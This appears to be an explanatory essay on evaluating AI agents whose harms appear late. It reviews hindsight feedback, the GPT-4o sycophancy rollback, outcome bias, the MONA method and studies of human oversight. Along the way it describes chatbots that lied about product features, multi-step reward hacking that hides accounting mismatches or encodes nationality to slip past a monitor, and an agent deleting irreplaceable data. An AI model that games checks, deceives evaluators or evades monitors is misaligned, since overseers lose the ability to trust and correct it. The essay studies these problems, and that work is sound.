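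Simulating the consequences requires a world model that the agent's own output can't sway. For a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt that generates the outcome. This is easy for a shopping chatbot because the facts about the products are in a table. It would be harder for a long-running agent whose log is the main record of what it did. If the agent wrote in its log that a mismatch was harmless, a simulator that relies on the log may well predict no harm.

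### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that give advice about products, restaurants and online courses. The shopping version worked like this:

1. Interaction: a simulated customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot has a full list of their features, but the customer doesn't.
2. Decision: the customer buys one of the three or nothing.
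3. Simulated outcome: the customer learns whether the purchase has the feature they needed. With "partial hindsight" they get limited information of this kind, and with "oracle hindsight" they get all of it.
4. Rating: the customer compares the service at two stores and picks the more satisfying one.
5. Training: the chatbot learns from 10,000 such choices.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on choices collected before step 3. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, outcomes and ratings, so the training used no human feedback.

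The researchers scored each purchase by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable item scored the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. In one case, two televisions had the required 8K resolution. They cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first scored 1 and buying the second scored 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a third set at $1,010 and falsely claimed that it had 8K. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

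The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, a small language model. Both measures run from −1 to 1. DPO learns directly from a fixed set of choices, while PPO uses a reward model.

| Feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
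| Partial hindsight, weaker simulator | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell, until customers would have been better off buying nothing. Restaurant and course advice followed the same pattern. With hindsight feedback, true utility was positive, but at 0.18 it was still far from the maximum of 1.

Training with hindsight also seemed to make a chatbot more truthful about other subjects. After another small model, Llama-3-8B, was trained this way on shopping alone, its average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50. After training with immediate feedback, the score was 0.43.

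### Testing the chatbots on people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 Americans to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained either on immediate feedback or with partial hindsight. Participants looked for a required feature, asked about the products, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase had the feature, and rated it again. Buyers then chose to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

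| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, that rating did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase served the customer.

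This is good evidence that people can miss a harm they would readily condemn once they saw it. It is weaker evidence about delay, because the typical participant finished the study in under five minutes. Nobody had to wait to find out that the television was disappointing, or weigh an immediate loss against a later one.

Hindsight might even reduce temporal discounting, because an evaluator who reads in one sitting that plan A cost $400 in January and plan B cost $3,000 in July is looking back on both losses. But the study didn't test this, and people might discount a loss in a simulated July much as they would a loss in a real July.

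### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

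OpenAI gives a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and released it. Immediate approval therefore misled the company in testing as well as in training.

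The case fits Liang and colleagues' theory but doesn't test it. OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account includes later ratings from the same users, so it isn't clear that they would have rated the flattering answers lower after a month. But the newsletter Interconnects AI suggests that flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. If so, asking a different person might help more than asking later. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

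### Asking more than once

A developer can collect both early and late judgments, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose. They tried this in a small study of chatbot users. Their browser extension, BITE, records an early and a late rating without treating either as correct.

In interviews, participants said they changed their minds because they had tried or checked the advice, not because time had passed. One had confidently repeated a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Participants raised their ratings of how harmful an answer was in 15 of the 71 conversations and never lowered them. This increase is suggestive but not statistically significant.

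The trial lasted two weeks, which was too short for slow consequences such as plan B's penalty to appear. The email that prompts the second rating is only a rough sign that something has happened. The researchers also can't tell whether the later ratings were better informed or reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was.

With the bookkeeping agent, a developer could ask the firm's owner for feedback in January, at the end of the quarter, and in July. The July feedback would be the most informative, but it might come too late to improve the same model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a model could go through two or three updates in six months. The July feedback could still help train a successor.

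Replaying past events shortens the wait for real outcomes. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents over weeks of replayed real events, whose outcomes arrive as the simulated days pass. In one approach, the agent receives a record after each day of its commitments and their outcomes. In another, three agents start together, and the weaker performers drop out on day 2 and day 7 to save money. The second approach would favor plan B, because on both days an agent that chose it would be $400 ahead of one that chose plan A, and outcomes that arrived later could not affect the selection.

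### What a simulation can leave out

A simulator with no information linking the database to the tax return will never generate a penalty. Evaluators might then approve plan B more confidently than before, because they would think they had seen how it turned out.

Liang and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point, since true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. But the simulation only involved determining whether a product had a feature. Predicting how an accounting error spreads through a firm is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes may need more adaptive simulation.

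The simulated evaluator is a separate source of error. Liang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with people in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. A model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 tries, so the result isn't conclusive. A majority vote also doesn't show how much people disagree.

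Predicting individuals is harder. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model was given some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. *TellOnce* (2026) tested simulated users on real corrections that five AI researchers had given to coding agents. The simulation recovered the preference behind a correction about 67% of the time. A firm's owner may have unusual views about risk that a simulated owner would miss, since such views are less clear-cut than whether a television has 8K resolution.

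Then there is the question of how far ahead to simulate. Liang and colleagues proved that hindsight feedback approaches a judgment of the whole future as the simulation gets longer. Whatever happens after N steps can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor for each step, and the best and worst rewards are the most extreme ones possible in a single step. Suppose a step is a month, γ is 0.9, and the firm could lose anything from nothing to $3,000 in any month. After a three-month simulation, the unseen future could still matter by up to $19,683. The limit doesn't fall below $200, the gap between plans A and B, until the simulation covers 47 months. This is a worst case, and six months would be enough to reveal plan B's penalty. But a developer who didn't know about the penalty might stop at five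 months, and plan B would appear to cost nothing.

Even in hindsight, evaluators can also miss harms they have no reason to look for. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the expensive one. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, but couldn't tell from the outcome that they had overpaid by $180. Evaluators can miss benefits too. Plan A's $400 cost is visible, but the penalty it prevents never happens, so an evaluator who sees only plan A's future sees no benefit from it.

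Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI that aims to please someone's future self has a reason to change that future self, even though people often judge better in retrospect. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up happy with her unhealthy diet and rates the assistant highly in hindsight.

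Looking further ahead doesn't reliably solve this. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon can expose the harm from a trick such as clickbait, which attracts attention at first but later erodes trust. But it also gives an AI time to benefit from slower kinds of influence. Simulated hindsight prevents the chatbot from using persuasion to improve the simulated outcome, but the agent may still sway the evaluator if it also explains that outcome. For instance, it could describe the tax penalty in July as bad luck that no bookkeeper could have avoided.

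### Judging a decision by its luck

Sometimes a penalty is just bad luck, and then knowing the outcome can make judgments worse. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome adds nothing to what the judge knows about the decision. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) found this bias across five studies with students. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

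Another of the studies used gambles, which are closer to plan B. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher when he would have lost the gamble (15.1) than when he would have won (9.3). An evaluator might likewise rate plan A lower after learning that the penalty would not have come.

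In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw one outcome. The *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* entry in FORRT's replication database lists this as the only replication of the 1988 study, and as a success. When the doctor made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made it, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects were larger than in 1988, perhaps because the original students saw both outcomes and some remembered their earlier answers. Evaluators who see a single simulated future would, like the 2023 participants, see only one outcome.

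Telling evaluators to ignore the outcome may not work. Most participants in the 2023 study thought that outcomes should count, and even the 44 who didn't gave ratings 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. Fleischhut and colleagues found that people's moral judgments of risky public decisions also shifted with the outcome. None of these studies involved an AI.

Using the outcome is sometimes reasonable, however. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be evidence of what the decision maker knew or of the odds in similar cases. An evaluator who had never thought about the tax return learns something important from a penalty, but one who already accepts the 20% risk learns nothing more from it about whether plan B was wise.

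### When each evaluator sees one future

Outcome bias becomes a serious problem when a harm is rare. Suppose a developer has a perfect simulator and shows each evaluator one future for each plan. In 80% of futures, plan B causes no harm, so evaluators who judge by what they see will choose it 80% of the time.

Training can exaggerate this majority. By the formula from Shapira and colleagues, an agent trained hard on these choices (with a β of 3) would pick B 98% of the time. The agent has learned to pick the plan with the larger expected loss, even though no one has discounted the future or misled anybody. Raising the penalty to $3 million wouldn't help, because the evaluators who see a penalty already choose plan A, and the rest never find out about it.

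*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) explains that when training data omit something that affects people's choices, learning from those choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule based on how often an option beats the alternatives rather than by how much. Here the missing information is which future each evaluator saw. The method tends to give extreme outcomes too little weight, which is a particular problem when a harm is rare but severe.

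The 80% figure holds only if every evaluator goes by the outcome. Those who know the odds and ignore the outcome they see will choose plan A, so plan B wins a majority only if more than five in eight evaluators go by the outcome. Random errors can also lower plan B's share. If evaluators chose the plan that was $400 cheaper only 60% of the time because they were unsure about small sums, but reacted more strongly to the $3,000 loss, the choices would split almost evenly.

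A more dependable remedy is to show each evaluator several futures of plan B. The table assumes that the futures are random and that evaluators choose the plan with the lower average loss.

| Futures of plan B shown | Penalties needed to make A look better | Evaluators who choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 3 | 79% |
| 100 | 14 | 95% |

Eight futures work less well than five, because one penalty in eight makes the average loss $375, just under the cost of plan A, while one in five makes it $600. The developer can avoid this by choosing five futures that match the odds, one with a penalty and four without, so that every evaluator sees an average loss of $600.

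The alternative is to keep showing evaluators one future but ask them how large the loss is instead of which plan is better. Over many evaluators, the answers average $400 for plan A and $600 for plan B. Outcome bias does no harm here, because each future counts in proportion to its cost. The $200 gap is twice the standard error after about 144 ratings of plan B.

An ordinary satisfaction scale could undermine this. If evaluators give 5 for no loss, 4 for a $400 loss and 1 for a $3,000 loss, plan B averages 4.2 and plan A averages 4. The scale has to let evaluators rate the penalty as seven and a half times as bad as the frozen invoices, if the firm considers it that bad.

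A handful of random futures will usually miss a very rare harm. If a harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, 99.5% of evaluators who see five futures will not see it. A developer could deliberately include a future where the harm happens and state its probability, but then the judgment depends again on whether people believe and use the odds.

Foresight feedback can lead to the same choice for a different reason. If the agent's reassuring report leads an evaluator to believe that the risk is 5%, the evaluator expects plan B to lose $150 and so prefers it to plan A. Asking for the size of the loss doesn't help, because the answer will be $150, and neither does averaging over a thousand people who have read the same report. Evaluators need to see the five futures, or some other evidence that the risk is 20%.

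If evaluators favour plan B, a developer can check why. If the votes for B come almost entirely from people who saw a future without a penalty, the cause is showing one future at a time. If people favour B before seeing any future, the developer should ask what risk they have in mind and what the agent told them about it.

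## Whether ordinary evaluators can foresee the consequences of long tasks

Rewarding an agent for how things turn out, in reality or in a simulation, can also teach it to produce outcomes that look good by means that nobody understands. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose the opposite of hindsight feedback. The developer rewards each action for how promising it looks to an overseer at the time, and never for what happens later. The overseer can be an evaluator or a reward model trained on evaluators' answers. In both cases the agent's foresight comes from people, so it matters a great deal how well people can foresee consequences.

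### Approval instead of outcomes

The proposal targets cheating that takes several steps, which Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. Suppose a developer will reward the bookkeeping agent if it certifies the accounts in July and an automatic check finds no mismatch. In January, the agent moves the mismatched entries to an archive that the check doesn't read. In July, it certifies the accounts and collects the reward. Neither step earns anything without the other, and an evaluator who saw the first step would probably think the agent was tidying up.

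Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such a plan because it credits early actions with later rewards. In each situation it favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, changes the second term:

immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Training is myopic, with the discount factor γ set to 0, so the agent learns to maximize only the immediate approval for each action. The overseer is supposed to consider the action's later consequences when giving that approval.

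Under MONA, the reward in July doesn't affect what the agent learns about its action in January. Archiving the entries earns only the approval it gets that day, which is close to nothing if it looks like harmless tidying. The agent therefore has no reason to learn the trick, even though the overseer never suspected one. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

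That last incentive is a weakness because a reassuring report that lowers the evaluator's estimate of plan B's risk to 5% can still earn approval within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues leave such deception to other methods, arguing that tricks within one step are usually easier to detect. They advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

### Three experiments without human overseers

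The experiments compared MONA with ordinary training. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. Under MONA, it earned less training reward but did better on the held-back tests. The two methods gave the same rewards at each step and differed only in that ordinary training also counted the reward for the code towards the tests.

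In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It summarised the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA models did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

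The monitor contributed little to this result. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. So the experiment is good evidence for cutting the link between steps, but we can learn little from it about how good the approval has to be.

The third experiment tested that directly in a small grid game. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. The MONA agent, which received approval based on a perfect forecast, pushed in one box as intended. Further runs added random noise to the forecast. With more noise, the agent had to look further ahead itself to do well, but even when the noise was large, it could do well without cheating if it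 looked some intermediate distance ahead.

Random noise is a fairly easy test, though. The experiment doesn't show how MONA would perform if most evaluators made the same error, such as discounting delayed harm or not knowing that a database supplies data for the tax return.

MONA also reduces performance, since an agent can't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't recognize the plan's value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that baffled top players but proved brilliant. A program trained on its overseer's approval would probably never have learned it. In 2025, the researchers judged that existing systems probably didn't need MONA, because developers could still spot and correct most cheating.

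Showing evaluators what an action leads to could bring back the multi-step tricks that MONA prevents. In the loan experiment, when the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision that a frozen model then made from it, the model writing the summaries went back to hiding nationality in them. This is the core of their disagreement with Liang and colleagues, whose simulated outcomes stop a chatbot from being rewarded for a false claim. MONA doesn't stop that, but a developer can't get both protections just by adding simulated outcomes to the approval.

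### The threshold for plan A

In the running example, plan A has an immediate reward of −$400 and nothing to fear later. Plan B has an immediate reward of 0 and an approval of −D × p × $3,000. An agent trained by approval therefore learns plan A only if

D × p > 400 / 3,000, or about 0.133

This is the same threshold as for a single choice between the plans, but now nothing later corrects a mistake. If the developer trained the agent on real outcomes, the penalties would eventually teach it that plan B loses $600 on average, whatever evaluators had thought in January. MONA deliberately keeps the agent from learning this, along with the harmful lessons, so the agent gives delayed harm whatever weight its evaluators give it.

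Moderate discounting wouldn't matter much here. Cropper and colleagues' five-year rate implies a six-month D of 0.92, so D × p is 0.18, well above the threshold. Not knowing about the tax return is more dangerous, because it makes p 0 regardless of the evaluator's D.

Suppose evaluators who know about the tax return score plan B's prospects at −$600 and everyone else scores them at 0. If the reward model learns the average score, plan A wins only if more than two thirds of evaluators know about the return. If evaluators vote for a plan instead, it is enough for more than half to know.

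The source of the approval also matters. Farquhar and colleagues list six sources, roughly from safest to least safe. The table shows plan B's score under each one for an overseer who accepts the 20% risk and doesn't discount. Plan A scores −$400 under all six.

| Source of approval | Plan B's score |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the job personally | −$400, if they would reconcile the records tomorrow |
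| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | −$600, if they expect the agent to keep ignoring the mismatch |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | −$600, if the predictor knows the odds |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the job | −$400, if they would reconcile the records tomorrow |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the job | −$600 on average, if the simulation includes the tax return |
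| The real outcome | −$600 on average |

The safest source does badly in this case. An overseer who would fix the mismatch tomorrow sees no difference between fixing it today and leaving it until then, so even slight discounting makes waiting score higher. With a D of 0.99 for one day, waiting scores −$396 and fixing it today scores −$400. The same is true each day after that, so the agent could put off the repair until the penalty arrives.

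The second source avoids this, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in most cases. But it is harder for the overseer, who has to predict both the agent's behaviour and the tax office's.

### How much there is to oversee

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by the evaluation organisation METR. Public models now complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours about half the time, and on METR's largely software tasks that length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's method, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling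 time barely changed in the reanalysis.

How long a task takes is different from how long its harm takes to appear. For example, an agent can decide in a few seconds to ignore a mismatch, and the penalty can come six months later. But a longer task contains more decisions like this, and an evaluator has to find the one that matters.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. An evaluator may be able to foresee the consequences of ten steps, but the recorded runs that Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* averaged about 30 steps on software and computer tasks, and some reached 200.

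### People checking an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people notice a problem that nothing on the screen points to. The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this on purpose, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, as when one user's AI cited an article that didn't exist.

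The researchers then watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which means it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

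In one silent defect that would suit the bookkeeping agent well, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not return to zero as it should.

Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first half of the session. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they found and fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second half. In 65 of the 71 attempts they did more than run the required checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that exposed the defect, and in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant. They did about as much checking in the second half as in the first, but they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better.

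Participants' confidence was a poor sign of whether they had caught a defect, since in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better sign. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. At 10.8 minutes a step, reviewing a 200-step run would take 36 hours. Most steps need far less attention than a whole programming task, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance which steps those are.

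Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, agents that usually get things right will be harder to oversee.

The study measured whether people could find an existing error, which is only part of foresight. An evaluator of plan B must also work out what the error will lead to. On the other hand, participants knew that nothing depended on the code, and one said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. The defects also varied in difficulty, with fix rates ranging from 8% for one task to 75% for the billing task, so the averages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

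With those cautions, we can compare the figures with the threshold. If 39% of evaluators foresaw the consequences of the mismatch, matching the share of defects fixed overall, plan B's average approval would be about −$237. The agent would then learn to leave the mismatch alone, even if every evaluator cared as much about July as about January.

### Experts and AI judges

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A 57% share would be enough in a vote, but it falls short of the two thirds that plan A needs when the reward model averages scores.

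Dissanayake and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of people with different skill levels overseeing an agent, but it concerns code. Nobody appears to have compared how accountants and lay evaluators judge the delayed harms of a bookkeeping agent. An accountant would be more likely to know that the database feeds the tax return, which corrects p, but there's no obvious reason for an accountant to have a higher D.

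Careful judges can agree with one another. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators independently find the first mistake in each of 2,518 recorded agent runs. The annotators had to judge each decision by what the agent knew at the time, which is close to the overseer's task in MONA. Their agreement on which step contained the first mistake, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.73, compared with 0.15 for the people who chose between repair plans. But finding a mistake is more a matter of fact than choosing a repair, and the annotators were labelling finished runs, so seeing what came later may have helped them.

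General-purpose AI models did much worse at the same task. The best of six located the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs, and the models did worse as the runs got longer. But a much smaller model trained on human labels beat all six. When it picked the best of several attempts by an agent, the success rate on one set of computer tasks rose from 82% to 90%. Labels from a few careful annotators can therefore be very useful if a model can learn from them.

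What such a model learns depends on what counts as a mistake. Rahman and colleagues counted something as a mistake only if it led the task away from any path that could still solve it. Plan B might not qualify, because the agent can ignore the mismatch and still send out the invoices. In one of their runs, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, and the run still counted as solved. Only a separate safety audit found such cases.

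Other work gives further reasons not to rely on a general-purpose model as the judge. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests AI judges on long computer tasks, reports that one model called 98.9% of runs successful when it wasn't shown the user's request, apparently because the runs looked finished. Judging errors also harm training data by letting in bad runs or removing useful examples. *Transect* (2026) adds that an AI judge can overstate its confidence and produces more text for people to check. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

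### Pointing people to the evidence

AI may be more useful for finding the decisions that people should review. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to a coding agent's action. They cut each record off just before the objection and asked AI monitors to identify the decision that prompted it, along with the evidence. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session was about to delete data the user wanted to keep.

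Eight models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of the sessions. This rose to 37–61% when the researchers reorganised the records so that each group of entries showed the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. With the original records, the average success rate across three of the models fell from 67% for the shortest third of inputs to 42% for the longest third. Reorganising the records raised the average for the longest third to 53%.

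The method also worked in five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, the training data included samples derived from the validation data, which made a model look better than it was. The agent didn't disclose this by default, but did when the researchers added their review tool. Five hand-picked cases can't show how often the tool would help. The experiments also scored AI monitors, not people, so whether human evaluators make better forecasts when they see this kind of evidence remains unknown.

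The people who missed silent defects were mostly looking in the wrong place, which gives some reason for optimism. For plan B, a good monitor would show the evaluator the mismatch, the agent's decision to ignore it, and the line of code that copies the database into the tax return. But if only the bookkeeper knows about the link, no monitor will find it in the agent's records.

### Choosing how to collect the feedback

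A developer first has to decide who judges. The programming study supports using people who know the subject, but their time is expensive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but to reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39% of its work and the other 30%. Developers could save expert time by sending experts only the decisions that a monitor flags, but the experts would then miss whatever the monitor misses.

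Evaluators might also improve with feedback. A developer could show them in July how their January forecasts had turned out, without using those outcomes to reward the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did better after seeing their first results, although they had also had more practice by then. Showing evaluators the outcomes would weaken MONA's protection a little, because some of that information would influence their later approvals. It would also provide an independent check on the evaluators. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that the step-by-step signals used to train agents and those used to test them may share the same mistaken idea of progress. Real outcomes that the agent never trained on could expose such a mistake.

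The next choice is which forecast to show evaluators. An agent can explain why its action is a good idea, but Farquhar and colleagues note that this makes deception within a single step more likely. A forecast from an independent source is safer, but people may not fully believe it. In Law and colleagues' experiments, people moved at most about halfway from their own estimate towards the experts' figure. An evaluator who starts at 5% and moves halfway to 20% ends up at 12.5%, just below the threshold, and still prefers plan B. Reasons might move people further than a number alone, but no study of AI agents appears to have compared the two.

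A single rating mixes p, h and D, so a developer could instead ask evaluators how likely the penalty is and how bad it would be, then multiply the answers. The evaluator with a D of 0.65 would then report a 20% chance of losing $3,000, and the agent would learn plan A. The evaluator who puts the risk at 13% would still favour plan B, but the developer could see why and offer better information. A developer that wants to discount later losses could choose the rate openly instead of inheriting it from its evaluators. Researchers have asked about likelihood and severity separately in surveys of AI risk, but apparently nobody has trained an agent on the product of the two answers and compared it with one trained on overall ratings. The method also would not help with evaluators who don't know about the tax return, since they would put the likelihood at zero.

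Ratings of any kind are poorly suited to preventing some harms, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The deletion can't be undone, it looks routine in a long log, and an evaluator who misses it once may teach the agent that it's acceptable. A fixed rule, such as requiring a backup before any deletion, doesn't depend on anyone's foresight or patience. Developers should preferably enforce the rule in the software the agent uses, because if they only penalise violations that a monitor catches during ordinary training, the agent may learn to avoid detection. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. Rahman and colleagues' audit shows why such rules are needed, but it didn't test any.

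Rules have their own costs, and they work only where developers already know which actions are dangerous. Suppose the firm requires its agent to reconcile every mismatch immediately, at $400 each, and only one mismatch in ten affects the tax return. The firm would spend $400 per mismatch to prevent an average loss of $60. A cheaper rule would have the agent report any mismatch in records that feed the tax return and let the owner decide whether to reconcile it. A developer can look up which records those are once, instead of hoping that two thirds of the evaluators know.
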